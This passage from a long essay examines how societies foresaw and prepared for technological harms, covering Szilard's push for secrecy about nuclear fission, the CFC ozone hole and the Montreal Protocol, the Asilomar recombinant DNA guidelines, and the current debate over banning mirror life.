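Szilard now needed to know whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits, and he wanted to hide the answer from Germany. Fermi, by then at Columbia University in New York, first dismissed the danger: "Nuts!" When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means "we may die of it". Even if Szilard and Fermi agreed on the 10%, they could still disagree about what to do. Szilard remembered that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down,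 while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, not to publish if uranium did release neutrons. A month later Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, showed that it does. Szilard's and Fermi's groups sent papers to a journal but asked it to delay printing them. Joliot's team published on 18 March. Szilard still wanted to withhold the papers, but the head of Columbia's physics department decided to publish, partly because Rabi believed that the results had already leaked to Illinois. The physicist there who knew of them had heard from Szilard and had promised to keep quiet.

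Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard won over American, British and Danish scientists, so one refusal was enough to defeat the plan. According to MIRI's summary, Joliot's paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project somewhat, but the delay may not have mattered much, because that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Szilard was right that a bomb was possible, but he overestimated how close Germany was to building one.

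Szilard's preparation later helped him in a way he had not planned. His guess about beryllium was wrong, but while studying it in 1934 he had found that it gives off slow neutrons when exposed to radium. Splitting uranium releases fast neutrons, so a beryllium source allowed him to tell the new neutrons from those he had put in. With that source, a borrowed $2,000 and some rented radium, he and Zinn did the decisive experiment in an afternoon.

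The secrecy campaign also got physicists into the habit of reviewing papers for security before publication. They began to withhold results in 1940, and the government later absorbed their system into its own. Wellerstein considers this Szilard's most important contribution, well ahead of the famous letter to President Roosevelt that he drafted for Albert Einstein in 1939. The system's creators expected it to be temporary, but much of the secrecy outlasted the war.

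### Polanyi's argument from unpredictability

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares research to a group of people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. They work fastest if each watches the others and adds a piece whenever a new place opens up, and a supervisor who directed every move would slow them down. Nobody knows in advance what the finished picture will look like. Practical uses are even harder to predict, because they are by-products of discoveries that nobody can predict. Polanyi concludes that governments cannot guide science towards useful ends: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

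His example comes from the BBC radio programme *The Brains Trust*. In January 1945 the panel had to name technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, then forty years old. Neither Polanyi nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of one. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, converting mass into energy according to Einstein's equation *E = mc²*.

But by January 1945 other people had already foreseen this use and scheduled it. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, told his government that bomb production should start around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945, and he estimated the cost at $400 million. According to Wellerstein's interview with Grace, the real cost was $2 billion and the first bombs were ready in July 1945. Polanyi and Russell did not know because the project was secret.

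Both men had met the idea before. Russell predicted in a 1923 book, quoted in the notes to his *The Atomic Bomb* (1945), that research on the atom would probably lead to "more deadly explosives and projectiles than any yet invented". Polanyi had heard of the chain reaction in the 1930s, when Weizmann asked him whether to pay for Szilard's experiments. Szilard recalls that Polanyi was in favour. The wording of the question may have misled them. Einstein's equation gives the energy that a nuclear reaction releases, but it doesn't show which nuclei will split, and Wellerstein argues that it mattered much less to building the bomb than people suppose. The panel might have given a better answer if asked about uses of nuclear physics.

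Polanyi admits that he and Russell could perhaps have done better. He relies more on the example of Einstein, who could not have foreseen the bomb when he began the work that led to relativity, because a dozen or more major discoveries had yet to be made. His argument about Einstein is convincing, but it concerns the 1890s. Russell could forecast the broad kind of use by 1923, Szilard could describe the principle by 1934, and Fermi could estimate its probability in 1939. An unforeseeable effect can become foreseeable within a few decades, well before it happens.

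Polanyi's conclusion may still be sound advice for funding basic research, which was his subject. He deliberately left out government and industrial laboratories, where people usually turn a known principle into a technology. His argument is therefore little help in judging whether a society can prepare once the principle is known. He also accepted that a society could stop a whole branch of science, as the Soviet Union had done with genetics.

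An expert's failure to foresee an effect doesn't show that nobody can foresee it. Others may know something he doesn't, or he may have ruled out one method and wrongly concluded that no method would work, as Rutherford did. The same caution applies to computer scientists who now say that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. But even when somebody does foresee an effect, that may be of little use to everyone else. A minister who wanted advice on atomic energy in 1933 would sensibly have asked Rutherford, and would have had no obvious reason to prefer Leo Szilard, a refugee without a post.

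### A selected success

Writers on the risks of new technology tell Szilard's story because he turned out to be right. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, for example, retells it as part of an argument about the dangers of AI. People whose equally speculative proposals came to nothing are much harder to find in the histories. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to regard Szilard as something of a crank until the discovery of fission.

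Scientists who ignore strange claims usually lose nothing by it. Polanyi gives an example from 1947, when the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that, if correct, would have been far more revolutionary than fission. Other physicists could find no fault in the experiments, but they didn't believe the results or bother to repeat the work, and they seem to have missed nothing by ignoring it.

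In emails published as *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) looked for other people who had made useful forecasts decades ahead, and found a mixed record. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius correctly worked out that carbon dioxide from burning fuel would warm the Earth. But he greatly underestimated how fast emissions would grow, expected the warming to be good for people, and was largely ignored. A 1975 report on American nuclear power stations predicted one accident with damage to the reactor core per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The accident at Three Mile Island came after about 500 years, although that reactor was of a type the report had not covered. Sinick was unimpressed even by Szilard, arguing that anyone could see that a concentrated source of energy might make a weapon and that the Nazis shouldn't have it. That seems too harsh, because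 the hard part was seeing how to release the energy.

These are a few well-known cases, so they cannot show how often warnings prove false or are ignored. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) compares the history of the bomb to another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can point out dangers but is not a map.

It is not clear that Szilard's contemporaries should have given him his £2,000, even though the sum was small and the argument for cheap precautions would justify spending it on even a slight chance that he was right. If his tests had revealed fission in 1935 and the news had spread, Germany would have had four more years before the war to work on a bomb.

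## Ozone-destroying chemicals and the harm nobody looked for

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers put into refrigerators and spray cans. They destroy ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. The first clear warning of this harm came more than forty years after CFCs went into use, whereas a few physicists foresaw the atomic bomb years before anyone could build one. No government had prepared for the damage to ozone, but several things that people had built for other reasons helped to limit it.

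### Why CFCs looked safe

Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley demonstrated a replacement to a meeting of chemists by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. The gas did not poison him or catch fire, and those were the dangers that mattered most in a kitchen.

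CFCs hardly react with anything. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, a history of climate science, people saw this stability as an advantage because the gases did not affect plants or animals. To find the danger, a tester in 1930 would have had to ask what happens to the gas after decades of drifting, when it reaches a height where sunlight can break it apart. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, part of a 2001 study of past hazards, treats CFCs as a case of ignorance rather than misjudged risk. The possibility of ozone loss had not occurred to anyone, so nobody had estimated its probability.

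The British scientist James Lovelock began measuring CFCs to find out whether the summer haze over rural England came from industry. CFCs made a good tracer because only industry produced them. The government turned down his funding request, but Lovelock recalls making the equipment for a few hundred pounds, and he got a semi-official place on a research ship. He found CFCs even far out at sea.

In 1973 James Lovelock wrote in *Nature*, referring to chlorofluorocarbons, that "the presence of these compounds constitutes no conceivable hazard". The Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* notes that he later found this to be completely wrong, and *The Discovery of Global Warming* suggests that he had not wanted to stir up environmentalists. The sentence may have accurately described what he could conceive of, but it held up as a forecast for only about a year.

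### What Molina and Rowland worked out

Measurements by Lovelock and others implied that most of the CFCs ever made were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would eventually go. Rain does not wash it out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere does not break it up. They calculated that it would last 40 to 150 years and slowly rise to between 20 and 40 kilometres, where harsher ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Each atom could then start a cycle of two reactions:

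- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), leaving a molecule of ordinary oxygen. In the second, that oxygen atom joins a loose one to form another molecule of ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine, unchanged, can react with more ozone. Rowland predicted that a single chlorine atom could remove thousands of ozone molecules this way, as Science News' *Freon* reported at the time.

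The long lifetime of CFCs made the problem much larger. In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of CFC production. If production stays constant and the average molecule lasts 50 years, the amount in the air rises until it equals 50 years' production, ten times the 1974 amount. If the average molecule lasts 150 years, it rises to thirty times that amount. A gas that broke down within a week would never build up beyond a week's production. A long lifetime also means that the amount falls slowly after releases stop. If the average is 50 years, about 82% of the gas remains ten years later.

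Atmospheric chemists could check these claims quickly because they had recently been studying another possible threat to the ozone layer. In the early 1970s Paul Crutzen and others warned that nitrogen compounds from human activities could destroy stratospheric ozone (IGSD, *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle*, 2021). Supersonic airliners were one suspected source. Physics Today reported in October 1975 that more than a dozen groups had estimated the effect of the aircraft, and that some of them then adapted their models to CFCs. Their results agreed to within a factor of about two. Basic knowledge of the stratosphere therefore served as general preparation for threats to the stratosphere, but it would not have helped if CFCs had caused liver disease instead.

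Governments were slow to act. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but an international treaty to limit production came thirteen years after the warning. According to the New Statesman (2012), hardly any university chemistry departments invited Rowland to speak for nearly a decade, and Lovelock thought Rowland was going too far.

### The hole that the models missed

In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Halley research station was thinning sharply every spring. They knew what was normal there because the station had measured ozone since the 1950s.

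Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) reports that nobody had observed less than 220 units before 1979. That year the lowest reading over Antarctica was 194. It fell to 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985, a drop of 36% in six years, and reached 73 in 1994. Forecasts in the mid-1970s had been for much smaller losses. Physics Today gave an eventual loss of 1.3% to 3% if CFC releases stopped at once, and at most 2% by 1975. These global averages did not strictly contradict a deep hole over one continent, but they did not suggest one either.

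The models left out the thin clouds that form in the stratosphere in the intense cold of the Antarctic winter. Reactions on the cloud particles put chlorine into forms that destroy ozone rapidly when the sun returns. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases. They had said that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles, but they had no idea how much this gap mattered. The size and location of the harm surprised even people who had correctly identified it and its cause.

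A satellite programme dedicated to monitoring stratospheric ozone had already detected the loss, but according to the European Environment Agency, the people analysing its results considered the low values suspect and set them aside. The agency describes the discovery at Halley as essentially an accidental by-product of research with another purpose, and is not reassured about deliberate monitoring.

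That judgement is fair, but the accidental discovery depended on decades of patient work. The Halley scientists tracked a broad indicator for long enough to know its usual range, which is what monitoring for unforeseen harms requires. Nobody can create such a record afterwards. If the measurements had begun in 1985, they would have shown low ozone with nothing to compare it to. The satellite programme shows that somebody also has to investigate the readings that look like errors.

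Monitoring still detected the damage late. By 1985 the ozone hole had been growing for several years, and the CFCs that caused it would stay in the air for decades. Of the four conditions for preparing for an unforeseen harm, timely detection is the one this case came closest to failing.

### A treaty that governments could tighten

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first it required rich countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by only half over about a decade, which would not have been enough. But the treaty obliged its members to review the science at least every four years. It also let them tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote if they could not all agree, without every country having to ratify the change. In 1990 the members agreed to phase CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996.

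This made the treaty useful against surprises. When the first limits proved too weak, governments could tighten them without starting again. The treaty needed to work this way partly because some substitutes were also harmful. The first replacements still destroyed some ozone, and the next were powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to limit under the same treaty.

Joe Farman, who led the British team that found the ozone hole, attributed the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, written after European ministers had accepted a complete phase-out in 1989. The world was lucky that a few companies made most CFCs and could develop replacements. Mégie (2006) argues that earlier precautions would have prevented the problem or shortened it at a fairly modest extra cost.

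If current policies continue, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These projections come from the 2022 scientific assessment, the latest complete one, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Scientists have released the executive summary of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

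The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual winds around Antarctica and still expects recovery later this century. The 2026 hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles, and NOAA scientists estimate that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their levels in the year 2000.

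The treaty also exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing the recovery, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay at up to a decade. Scientists can notice such problems only while they keep measuring, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a September 2026 warning from the WMO that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

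### Persistence as a warning sign

The European Environment Agency argues that people had grounds for caution about CFCs from the start, even though they could not have named the harm. The chemicals were new to nature, lasted a long time and spread everywhere, so anyone could have deduced that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. Munthe's checklist for biotechnologies relies on similar features.

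The stability that made CFCs persist also made them safe to keep in a kitchen. Many long-lasting substances do no known harm. If a government had banned CFCs in 1930 because they persist, people would have had to keep using toxic refrigerants such as ammonia and methyl chloride.

The warning sign could have justified something milder than a ban. A refrigerator holds its gas until it leaks or somebody scraps it, whereas a spray can releases all of its gas within weeks or months. Governments could have allowed the sealed uses, delayed spray cans until somebody knew where the gas went, and paid chemists to find out. Lovelock's voyage shows that the measurements were cheap, at least after he invented a sensitive enough detector in 1957. They would have shown that the gas was accumulating, but not that it was dangerous.

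### How often someone warned early

CFCs are one of fourteen hazards in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The report dates the first accounts of injury from radiation to 1896, and the first clear warnings about asbestos to 1898 and about CFCs to 1974. In all fourteen cases, nobody took preventive action despite early warnings, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume (2013). That volume added hazards such as the pesticide DDT and climate change, and the same is true of most cases across the two volumes.

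The European Environment Agency's cases don't show that most harms from technology come with a warning. The agency chose them for a book about early warnings and asked each author when the first credible one came, so it was unlikely to include a harm that came without one. It also concedes that most of the authors had taken part in the events and held strong views. Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on the ozone layer. And a warning can come early enough to prevent some damage but very late in the life of a technology, as the one about CFCs did.

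The two volumes are better evidence about why governments fail to act. The agency distinguishes *institutional ignorance*, where someone has the relevant knowledge but decision-makers don't, from *societal ignorance*, where nobody has it. It finds institutional ignorance in most of the 2001 cases. In the late 1960s, for example, a British committee warned that routine use of antibiotics in livestock would breed resistant bacteria, but researchers did not follow up its concerns until the 1990s. A better forecast would have helped little in that case, because the committee had already predicted the problem.

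Some harms did come as a complete surprise. Doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriages, and decades later some of their daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer. But trials in 1953 had already shown that the drug did not work for certain groups of women. If regulators had acted on those results, they would have prevented some of the cancers even without knowing about the risk. Checking whether a product works is therefore an inexpensive general safeguard against its unknown side effects.

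### Counting false alarms

One argument for waiting is that people also raise alarms about harmless things, and acting on all of them would be expensive. The agency looked for false alarms for the 2001 volume and asked industry representatives to suggest some, but found none it considered suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions two candidates for later study, the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and the Y2K computer bug.

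Hansen and Tickner tried again, building on a count they had published with a colleague in 2007. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified:

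- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a blight returned, which it did not.
- In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs.

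About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the rest were scares that no regulator had acted on, or cases where a critic had looked at only one of several dangers. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes counting false alarms but objects that the criteria are questionable and label very uncertain risks "real" even where nobody has shown any harm. A critic at Cambridge Network makes a similar complaint about "high confidence", which is a subjective judgement by the people doing the counting. The standard is hard to meet, and Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If all the unsettled cases proved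 harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from 4 to about 33.

The definition also leaves out harmful scares that regulators didn't act on. Many British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism. The fear was unfounded and vaccination rates fell, but the case doesn't count as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

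Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation, including one by Wildavsky. The critics presumably picked examples they thought were strong, so it weakens their argument that so few held up. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some industries deliberately cast doubt on real risks. But 4 out of 88 doesn't measure how often precautions are mistaken. To estimate that, somebody would have to start from a list of precautionary rules, including those nobody had complained about, and find out how many guarded against a real danger. That would be hard, because little evidence emerges that a substance was harmless if a ban kept it off the market.

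The count is even weaker evidence about general preparedness, because all four false alarms began with a specific forecast. The swine flu programme followed an outbreak among twelve soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died. The government committed $135 million, and 40 million people had the vaccine, which killed some of them. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine but storing it until an epidemic looked more likely. That would have avoided the deaths, but officials feared that distribution would take too long. They had some reason to, because in the 1957 epidemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began.

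## Recombinant DNA and mirror life, with rules made before any accident

Biologists have twice tried to set limits on a technology before it did any harm, whereas governments began to restrict CFCs only after the gases had been leaking into the air for decades. In the 1970s biologists slowed work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they could not tell whether it was dangerous. Mirror life would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in known life. It does not exist yet, and since 2024 a group of scientists has argued that nobody should create it.

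### The pause of 1974

By 1973 biologists could cut a piece of DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and put the result into a bacterium, which copied the foreign piece each time it divided. An animal's DNA is far too long to study all at once, so having many copies of one short stretch helped greatly. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to give it DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked whether the bacteria might escape and spread cancer among people. Berg could not rule it out, so he put off the experiment.

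In a July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked other scientists to defer two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the technique, so the group was also deferring its own work. As far as anyone knows, other researchers complied.

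### Matching containment to a rough guess

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast to decide whether the pause should end. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in their summary of the meeting, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate, and gave this as their reason for caution. They still concluded that most of the work should go ahead, provided each experiment was contained in proportion to its estimated risk. They accepted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

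| Judged risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted entry, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps leaks flowing inwards, weakened bacteria |
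| High | Modified organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Airlocks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air |
| Too high for now | DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, large cultures that make harmful products | Deferral, because no available containment seemed good enough |

Nobody had a probability for any row of this table, but the participants had reasons for the order. For example, they put DNA from warm-blooded animals in a higher category than DNA from fish because it seemed more likely to contain a hidden virus that could infect people. A ranking like this is enough to decide which experiments should get the best laboratories, but not how strict the whole scale should be. The participants could have moved every experiment up or down a level, and no evidence available in 1975 would have proved them wrong. Croy's objection about the cost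 of flexibility applies to containment too.

The participants emphasized biological barriers most, meaning bacteria too delicate to live outside a laboratory and carriers of foreign DNA that could not spread to other bacteria. Berg and colleagues expected these to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. Using bacteria that die outside the laboratory protects people whether the foreign DNA would have caused cancer, made a toxin or done something nobody had thought of, as long as the harm depends on the bacteria surviving.

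### The 1976 guidelines and how they loosened

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, they were modeled on the meeting's recommendations. The NIH set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, assigned a combination to each kind of experiment and prohibited a few kinds outright. Scientists could lose their grants for breaking the rules, but companies that took no federal money could ignore the rules. The think tank ORF Middle East traces the biosafety levels that laboratories worldwide now use partly to Asilomar.

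The middle level of biological containment required that the foreign DNA survive outside the laboratory in no more than one bacterium in 100 million. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, met this standard by building a strain of *E. coli* that needed chemicals rarely found elsewhere. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so at that survival rate a spill of one millilitre would leave about ten survivors, and a spill of ten litres about 100,000. This is one reason to treat large cultures more strictly, as the Asilomar participants did when they set a ten-litre limit for some experiments.

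The summary of the Asilomar meeting listed what scientists needed to find out, beginning with whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab. Much of the answer came quickly. British researchers had volunteers swallow the standard laboratory strain, and it usually disappeared from their guts within days. Infectious-disease specialists at a 1977 workshop concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn that strain into an epidemic germ by accident. Other researchers discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium given an unmodified animal gene usually can't make the animal's protein. NIH scientists also gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus.

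The NIH relaxed its initially strict guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, as the Asilomar participants had intended. By the early 1980s most experiments with the standard strain needed little more than ordinary good practice. Governments took the opposite approach under the Montreal Protocol, starting with weak limits and tightening them.

### Objections from both sides

Some scientists thought the hazards too speculative to justify any rules. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, warned at Asilomar that provisional advice would harden into law. For a time it seemed he might be right. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months, and Congress considered a series of bills. None passed, so the NIH could loosen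 its rules on its own.

The rules did delay some research. Work with human genes required such strict containment that in 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to try to copy the gene for human insulin. Genentech, a young company, avoided the strictest rules by building the gene chemically, and beat the Harvard team. American regulators approved the resulting insulin in 1982, only seven years after Asilomar, so the rules cannot have delayed it for very long.

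Other critics thought the rules too weak. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected in 1976 that nobody can recall a new form of life once it has been released. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and altering human genes off the agenda so that the meeting could focus on laboratory safety. That made agreement easier but left a serious gap, because containment protects against accidents but does not stop someone who wants to cause harm. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly expanding a weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering.

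### What a clean record can prove

No known epidemic has come from the kind of research discussed at Asilomar. Supporters of the rules can say they worked, and opponents can say there was never any danger. The record from the strict years cannot settle this, because both explanations predict no epidemic.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that someone in 1976 thought the hazard equally likely to be real or imaginary. An imaginary hazard could cause no accident, and a real one under good containment might still have a 95% chance of causing none. A clean record would then lower the probability that the hazard was real only from 50% to 49%. Years of work in ordinary laboratories provide a much better test. If a real hazard had only a 5% chance of staying hidden through those years, a clean record would bring the probability below 5%.

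Laboratories have now worked under the lighter rules for more than forty years, so the DNA placed in the moderate category in 1975 was probably much safer than people feared, at least in terms of obvious harms. A slight rise in some common illness might have gone unnoticed. The conclusion also doesn't extend to genes from the most dangerous pathogens. Laboratories still handle them under strict containment, so the record for those genes is as ambiguous as the one from the 1970s.

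Records of escapes would help separate the two explanations. If staff often carried modified bacteria home and stayed well, the bacteria were harmless. If none ever got out, containment may have prevented harm. Berg and colleagues recommended regular health checks for everyone in the laboratory, including blood tests, which could have provided some of this evidence.

The strict rules may have been sensible in 1975 even if they proved unnecessary, just as fire insurance can be sensible for a house that never burns down. They took some time and money, but they let most of the research continue and produced the knowledge that allowed the NIH to relax them. It is fairer to criticize the NIH for taking about eighteen months after the 1977 workshop to do so.

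### The case against mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules and could reproduce.

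Mirror life's strangeness once seemed to make it safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, a 2026 article on governance, describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed that mirror organisms would neither interact with other life nor affect it. People once thought CFCs were safe for a similar reason.

Church later changed his mind. He was one of 38 authors of an article in *Science* in December 2024, most of whom had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major danger. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued as follows:

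1. Immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they would probably respond poorly to mirror bacteria.
2. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems like an invasive species.
3. No containment is reliable enough, because laboratories have accidents and other people could repeat the work without the safeguards.
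4. Medicines might protect some people or crops, but nobody could protect whole ecosystems.
5. The benefits are small, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways.
6. So nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

The second step is the most uncertain. Adamala and colleagues say that they cannot rule out lethal infections across many species, which is a much weaker claim than saying such infections are likely. But the argument doesn't depend on a high probability. If the possible loss is a million times larger than the benefit, a chance of about one in a million is enough to outweigh the benefit. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson quotes the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who argue in much the same way that people must take even the remotest chance of an existential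 accident seriously.

On its own, that reasoning would justify banning almost anything, because someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. The case against mirror life is stronger because it has some experimental support, as mirror proteins provoke only weak immune responses in tests. Forgoing mirror life would also sacrifice little if the fears turned out to be wrong. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which already existed and gave countries a strategic advantage when experts warned about them.

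At the time of Asilomar, recombinant DNA work was already under way, but nobody knew whether or how it would cause harm. The danger of mirror life is better understood, because scientists have proposed a mechanism of harm, though nobody can yet make it. It has nevertheless led to a call for a ban rather than the graded containment used for recombinant DNA. Biologists in the 1970s could let the milder experiments proceed, test the bacteria and correct their rules, but the most informative experiment on mirror bacteria would be to make one. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* quotes notes from a British government meeting in January 2025, according to which people won't understand many of the risks "unless it comes into being". Scientists can still learn something from safer tests, such as exposing immune cells to isolated mirror molecules,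 which Adamala and colleagues suggest they consider.

Mirror life is therefore not a harm that nobody can name, and anyone who still wants to wait needs another argument.

### Whether the warning came too early

The best-known critic is Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) agrees that forbidding the creation of dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but he objects to limiting basic research so far in advance. His group took nearly four years to make a single large piece of mirror protein, and a bacterium contains hundreds to thousands of kinds of component, some of them not yet characterised. He adds that a complete mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do, because some of its other components are less uniform in handedness.

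Zhu compares early limits on mirror biology to banning molecular cloning, the copying of recombinant DNA, long before it was used to produce insulin. But the rules that followed Asilomar were in place before then and did not prevent it, because they let most of the work continue. The *Science* article also does not call for limits on most research on mirror molecules. The comparison is a good argument against a broad ban, but it does little to show that narrow rules would be a mistake.

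Scientists disagree about how narrow the rules should be. Adamala and colleagues would prevent people from making the organism or certain large sets of components. According to WHO, some scientists want to draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery with which a cell makes proteins. Zhu has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016 and expects it to speed up drug discovery. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* reports that Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, also warned against restricting research too early. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, describes a proposal for a few clear red lines instead of global frameworks that try to anticipate every danger.

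Zhu prefers what he calls adaptive governance, in which governments update their policies as knowledge grows. He proposes a checkpoint, the day someone uses biological parts to assemble an ordinary, non-mirror cell that can reproduce. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so he thinks there would still be time to regulate. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) disagree in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study from the research institute RAND. They see few reliable warning signs and argue that containment and defence may become impossible as soon as somebody creates mirror life.

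Zhu's plan works only if the gap between the checkpoint and the first mirror organism is longer than governments need to act. Nobody knows how long that gap would be. The NIH issued its guidelines two years after the 1974 letter, but the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing now on rules that would take effect at the checkpoint, a kind of if-then commitment. This would still fail if someone found a route to mirror life that bypassed the checkpoint.

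Experts disagree widely about when mirror life could be created. In 2024 Adamala and colleagues put the ability to create it at least a decade away. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), a report on two Japanese symposia, mentions one estimate of 10 to 30 years, while a leading scientist in the audience thought even 100 years might not be enough. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, advances in synthetic biology and AI are bringing mirror life closer.

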